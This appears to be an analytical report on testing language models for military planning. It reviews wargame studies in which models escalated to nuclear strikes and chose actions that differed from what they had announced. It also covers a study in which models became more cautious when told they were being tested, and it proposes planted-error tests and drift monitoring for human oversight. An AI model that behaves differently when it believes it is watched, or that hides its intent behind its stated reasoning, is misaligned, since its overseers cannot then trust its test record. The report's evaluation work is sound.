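In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model privately assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

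Tactical nuclear strikes took place in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have considered it the most restrained of the three models. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

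Gemini made much the same mistake as that tester would have. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. The record of restraint was accurate, but it came from turns when defeat was not yet imminent.

The models' private reasoning contained information that their moves did not. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. This happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident, which its opponent could not distinguish from a deliberate attack. In the game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed territory.

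On turn 13 of a game with the same scenario, GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst case. An officer who read that would have had a reason to test the model with a deadline.

But a stated worry did not reliably lead to caution. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Written reasoning may also leave out what drove a choice, as the tests with planted cues showed, so these passages are more useful for deciding what to test next than for predicting what a model would do.

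### What else changes the answer

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. In half the trials, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for every model.

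The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and there was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilians. Few tests are labelled so explicitly, but if a force's tests are easy to recognise, its models may be more cautious in them than in a real crisis.

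Jensen and colleagues measured how stable models' answers on nuclear policy are by giving each of eight models the same 9,514 prompts five times. On prompts about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of these nuclear options were threats, and each model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

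The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Consistent answers are also not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but chose nuclear use most often.

Even the language of a prompt can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, presented nine models with a board game in which they advised a nuclear power against an opponent that could not retaliate. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch, in 30 runs of each kind:

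| Situation | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and only a launch would win | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Claude's written reasoning was a useful sign of whether it would launch. In the English runs where it was already winning, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral terms caused the restraint. Allied staffs who ask the same model the same question in their own languages could still get different advice and wrongly attribute the difference to their situations.

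Wording seems to matter less in simpler tasks. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presented the same odds to seven models as gains or as losses, as one might write "90 of 100 will survive" or "10 of 100 will die". The wording changed the category of recommendation in 32.4% of cases, though it rarely turned a yes into a no. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that rewording the instructions for labelling the emotion in a text typically changed GPT-6 Luna's scores by less than two points. A staff might therefore worry less about wording when a model sorts reports than when it recommends how much risk to accept.

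In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, the wargamers League and Dawson (2026) found that the players' goals may matter more than the choice of model. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and the models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when they gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves.

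*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also found that framing had a strong effect in a game about Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, and a prompt that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. A commander's order normally contains an objective and often a deadline, so tests without them may not reliably predict how a model will respond to a real order.

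### How human wargames compare

Armies have long used wargames with human players, which have many of the same weaknesses as tests of language models. League and Dawson point out that most wargames are run only a few times, that players' backgrounds and moods affect the results, and that the games push players to act when real leaders might wait. Nobody can check games about nuclear war against reality, whether people or models play them, because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war.

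Tests of models have a clear advantage over wargames with human players, because a headquarters can use exactly the version that testers examined, and testers can run it thousands of times. The officers who play a wargame are often not the people who will command in the war, and once they have played a crisis, they cannot come to it fresh again. But human players can draw on their own fear of war, which Payne suggests models may lack.

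Both kinds of game are best used to look for problems. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that wargames with language models should stress-test the models, and should not inform plans or doctrine without a safety case that others can audit. Testers can learn from a single game that a model can recommend an unlawful strike, but even after 100 games of good behavior they do not know what it will do under conditions that none of the games included.

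### What transparency adds when tests are weak

In the headquarters example, a commander who knows only the system's 91.5% test score will trust a radio-only position far too much. If the screen shows that no drone has confirmed the position, the commander can use the 60% figure instead. To do this, the commander needs a record of the system's sources and its test results broken down by type of source, but doesn't need to know how the system works.

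A planning tool could show its other assumptions in the same way. In this invented example, the tool drafts courses of action:

| Condition | Tested range | Present case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | March version | March version |
| Age of position reports | Up to 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Enemy jamming | None or light | Heavy |
| Time to decide | No deadline | 2 hours |

Three of the four conditions are outside the tested range, so the tool's record is weak evidence that this plan is good. The commander might ask for newer reports, have the staff write their own plan, or use the tool only to list options.

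Logs and staff officers should fill in the last column, because the model might routinely write that conditions are normal.

A table like this can include only conditions that someone thought to record. Before Payne's games, few testers would have listed a deadline as one. Every real case will also differ from the tests in some way, and people have to judge which differences matter. An officer who has tried to break the system, as Wood recommends, is likely to judge that better than one who has only read its scores.

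### Limiting a system and watching for drift

Software can enforce some of these limits by comparing each request with the tested conditions and either blocking it or marking the answer as untested. Blocking makes sense for target recommendations, while a warning may be enough for a supply summary. If the software blocked every unfamiliar request, staff could lose the tool at the start of a war, when they have the most work.

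A fixed request form would reduce the effect of wording, because officers would fill in fields instead of composing a prompt. For important requests, the software could also send the model several wordings of the same request and show how closely the answers agree. If they disagree, officers would have good reason to slow down. Agreement is only weak reassurance, as the consistent answers from Gemini show.

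Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* proposes access rights that cover one purpose and then expire, so that nobody accidentally uses an exercise tool in real operations. A force could likewise end permission to use a model whenever the supplier changes it.

Even a system that stays within its limits can become less reliable over time, which engineers call drift. One cause is an unannounced update by the supplier. To detect drift, a headquarters could run the same 200 questions every day. If the model normally gets 180 right, a score of 168 or lower would occur by chance on fewer than 1 day in 100 and would justify an investigation. Staff should keep the questions secret from the supplier, which could otherwise train the model on them.

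Drift can also come from a change in the war, which a headquarters cannot detect with stored questions. It has to watch the incoming cases instead. In the earlier example, the share of positions with drone confirmation fell from 90% to 50%. Staff could see this within a day, long before they knew how many positions were wrong.

Deception is much harder to detect, because a competent enemy makes false signals look like ordinary ones. Staff can compare the system's claims with what troops later find, but this takes time and covers only the places troops reach. They can also insert false reports, as Eurasia Review recommends, and see whether the system or the officers stop them. Such trials show how well the headquarters resists tricks its own staff can think of, but the enemy may use others.

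A headquarters also needs a named officer who is responsible for acting on the warnings and can suspend the model, and a staff that has practised working without it.

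## Why there is no accepted measure of sufficient transparency

Military rules typically require that the right people "appropriately" understand a system, but they do not specify what a person who understands it should be able to do, or how well. Nobody can yet check whether this requirement is met. By contrast, if a headquarters limits a planning tool to position reports less than 6 hours old, software can check each case against that limit.

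Suppose two testers examine the same planning tool. One asks 20 officers how a language model works and what data this one uses, and 18 give good answers. The other gives the same officers ten plans, five with a serious error, and asks which they would send back. The officers do no better than chance. Both tests measure some kind of understanding, but the tool passes only one. Reliability is easier to measure, because testers can calculate how many error-free trials would show that a system meets a required error rate.

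The vague wording has a purpose, because a single threshold would not suit every system. An officer needs to understand much less about a tool that drafts leave forms than about one that ranks targets. But a force could set a different threshold for each system, as it can for reliability, if it had a way to measure transparency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which specialises in measurement, published principles for explainable AI in 2021 and presented them as a step towards measuring the quality of explanations. Researchers now have several candidate measures, but none has an accepted pass mark.

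### What each candidate measure misses

Faithfulness scores measure how often an explanation reports what produced the output. They depend heavily on how strictly testers define faithfulness, as METR's experiment with clues showed. Even when the score is perfect, a reader may not understand the explanation or have time to finish it. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) therefore recommends separately validating the program that generates explanations, mainly by algorithmic tests. A good result on those tests would matter to a developer or an investigator, but it would not show that a commander makes better decisions.

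User satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure and probably the most misleading. Readers of the exam answers, for example, liked the one-sided argument but accepted more wrong answers with it than in any other condition.

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system", often on a scale from 1 to 7. A higher score is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. The score is also hard to compare with a test record, because nobody knows whether 5.6 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that is right 85% of the time. Testers could instead ask officers how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right, but an officer could correctly answer 85 without knowing which 15 to reject.

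Asking people to predict the system's next output is a more demanding test, because they cannot pass it just by liking the explanation. *Evaluating Explainability*, a set of lecture slides, still calls it an insufficient test of understanding. An officer who has noticed that a tool always prefers the road listed first can predict its rankings perfectly without knowing which road is best. The slides make the same objection to measuring whether people complete a task, but it is weaker in that case, since a commander who reliably stops wrong strikes is doing what matters most, at least until conditions change.

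The rates of accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice come closest to what a commander needs. They also show what the other measures can hide. In this invented example, officers see 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, with one of two displays:

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
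| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The explanation raises satisfaction, trust and the number of correct decisions. With it, the officers accept eight more right recommendations but also five more wrong ones, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The officers have become more willing to accept recommendations, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their sensitivity, *d′*, is 1.29 without the explanation and 1.26 with it.

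These rates have weaknesses too. They depend on the test cases, since officers will catch glaring errors with almost any display. They also reflect the officers, the model and the display together, so testers have to compare the display with another one under the same conditions to learn what it contributes.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted how often researchers test their methods on people. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

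The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the search found. Even if all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be only 3.3%. The total may also include papers whose explanations were never meant for ordinary users, which would make the neglect look worse than it is.

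Many of the existing tests would not help a buyer. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues found that many papers merely asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had obvious flaws. Pičulin and colleagues report that most user studies had no baseline for comparison or no placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. Without a placebo, researchers cannot tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence.

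Medicine does somewhat better. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, 193 of 371 publications in that field validated their explanations in some way. But the most common method was to ask experts or users, and only ten publications used quantitative metrics. A radiologist's opinion that an explanation looks plausible has much the same weakness as an officer's opinion.

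*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how researchers evaluate explanations in recommendation systems, software that suggests films or products. It identified five approaches: case studies, comparisons between systems, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and tests in operation. CSET found that researchers strongly favoured checking whether a system matched its designers' specification over whether it worked as intended in the real world.

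A military buyer could easily confuse whether an explanation feature meets its specification with whether it helps officers judge recommendations. A contract might require a screen to list the five factors that most influenced a recommendation, and a tester could confirm that it lists the right five, but the officers might still approve every recommendation. CSET found that researchers used "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, so two suppliers could both promise explainability and mean different things. CSET is cautious about applying its findings beyond recommendation systems.

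### The graded levels in IEEE 7001

The closest thing to an official scale is the standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, a professional body of engineers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard and argues that transparency can be measured and tested. The draft separates five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the final standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

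This improves on "appropriate" because a buyer could require one level for users and a higher one for investigators. But a commander who reads a paragraph written by a model in a staff paper, and never uses the tool, does not clearly belong to any of the five groups.

The larger problem is that a system can reach a level without anyone testing whether its transparency helps the people who use it. According to IEEE, developers can determine a system's level of compliance while they are still designing it, before any officer has used it. If a level required a button that makes the system explain its last action, an inspector could confirm that the button works without learning whether the explanation helps anyone notice a mistake.

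Most of these measures were not designed for language models. IEEE released its standard in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and CSET studied recommendation systems. In older systems, the ability to produce an explanation at all was some evidence of careful design, but almost any language model would meet the requirement for an explanation button, even if its answers were poor. Researchers developed the tests with planted cues specifically for language models, but those tests measure faithfulness and don't involve an officer making a decision.

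### Why the Pentagon has not filled the gap

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office reviews how the department has carried it out. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort, some of them to develop the tools and processes for applying the department's AI principles. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 remained incomplete in April 2026. Seven of the Responsible AI Division's ten posts were also vacant, and officials did not expect to fill them during a reorganisation.

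These figures suggest that the department has very few people who could develop a measure of transparency and persuade the services to use it, though they do not show that the unfinished work would have produced such a measure.

The services also lack common guidance. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Under the Defense Department's 2022 plan, it was supposed to adopt a charter, but it still had none in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Air Force officials told GAO that while the council wasn't meeting, they struggled to obtain other services' practices as they set up their own oversight. ExecutiveGov mentions that another lapse could leave problems unresolved, including uneven readings of the guidance. If two services read "appropriate" differently, neither can rely on the other's approval of a tool,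 even one they have both bought.

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects from June to August 2025. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of the ten respondents had identified risks in operational use. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six tenets for Responsible AI. In an NPR report carried by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so a project could ignore them without breaking a rule.

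The ten projects are a small selection from at least 378, and GAO warns against generalising from them. Even ideal survey answers from all ten respondents would have shown that their offices had set up oversight and monitoring, but not that an officer could recognise a wrong output.

Classification makes comparison harder. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps response that said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where staffs handle the most sensitive targets and plans. Four years earlier, GAO had found that the department's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. A unit on a secret network may therefore have to invent its own test, and others may never learn the result.

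Suppliers' secrecy is another obstacle. An Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This can prevent specialists from inspecting a model or running some tests of faithfulness. But it doesn't justify failing to test officers, because testers don't need access to the weights to put errors into a model's output and count how many an officer catches.

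In the meantime, a Marine Corps message quoted by DefenseScoop makes all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output from GenAI.mil" before official use. Nobody can show that they have verified an output well enough, or that a colleague has not. The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

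### A test with planted errors

A usable measure would have to specify the user, the decision and the time available. Testers would plant errors in the model's output, and the measure would set a pass mark for catching them. It would also have to limit how much correct output the user may reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error.

The pass mark can follow from the harm a headquarters is willing to risk. If a model gets *E* files wrong in every 1,000, and the headquarters will let no more than *T* of them through, officers must catch at least this share:

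1 − *T* ÷ *E*

If a model gets 50 files wrong and no more than 10 of those errors may go uncaught, the people checking its output must catch 80% of them. With the same limit, they must catch 95% if the model gets 200 files wrong, but only half if it gets 20 wrong. How much transparency is sufficient therefore depends on how reliable the model is, which may be one reason no general threshold has emerged.

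In a hypothetical exercise with invented numbers, twenty officers from a targeting staff each review 30 files written by a language model. They have ten minutes per file to decide whether to pass it to the commander or send it back. Six of each officer's files contain a planted error, such as an outdated database entry, a citation that does not support its claim, or the omission of a report that the building is a clinic. Each officer sees half the files, including three with errors, on the current display and the other half on a new display that links every claim to a dated source. The testers rotate the files so that each one appears equally often on both displays.

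| | Current display | New display | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 33 of 60 (55%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 54 of 60 |
| Sound files sent back | 24 of 240 (10%) | 19 of 240 (8%) | No more than 24 |
| Median time per file | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | Limit of 10 |

The pass mark is 54 because the headquarters wants 95% confidence that officers would catch more than 80% of such errors in the long run. With 51 caught out of 60, the long-run rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, in which case 13 wrong files in every 1,000 would get through instead of 10. The new display is clearly better than the old one, but the exercise has not shown that it is good enough. A study that only compared the two displays would not have revealed this.

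The exercise takes up to 100 hours of officers' time, plus the work of preparing the files. A force would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the model changed, and might resent doing so every month. That is a reason to reserve such tests for decisions where an error would do the most harm.

A more serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Testers can plant only the mistakes they can think of, and a model's own mistakes may fit more smoothly into the surrounding text. It would help to use errors that staff have found in past operations, such as the outdated entry for the school in Minab. But the tests would still omit errors that nobody has noticed, which are likely to be the hardest to catch.

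Officers will also be more alert in an exercise, particularly if a fifth of the files contain an error. The headquarters could instead plant errors in the normal flow of work, at a rate of perhaps one file in 100. Collecting 60 planted errors would then take 6,000 files, or 1,000 hours of review at ten minutes each. A planted error could also go unnoticed and reach a real operation, so the system would have to withdraw each one before anyone could act on it.

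Once people know the pass mark, they will prepare for it. Officers may learn to look for old dates because the last exercise contained many of them, and a supplier may design a display that highlights exactly the errors in the test. Testers can change the errors and keep them secret, but secrecy makes it harder for forces to compare their results.

Planting errors in a plan works better for facts than for judgements. Testers can write a course of action that relies on a collapsed bridge and see whether officers notice. Nobody knows the right reading of the enemy's intentions, so testers cannot plant a wrong one. For such judgements, the exercise can show only whether officers notice that a claim is an assumption.

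Those who want commanders to follow the reasons for a strike could add that catching errors does not meet the legal requirement to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. An officer might find every outdated entry without ever considering that harm. Testers could include some files that are factually accurate but describe an attack that military lawyers consider clearly disproportionate. An officer who approved such an attack would fail, however many outdated entries they had found.
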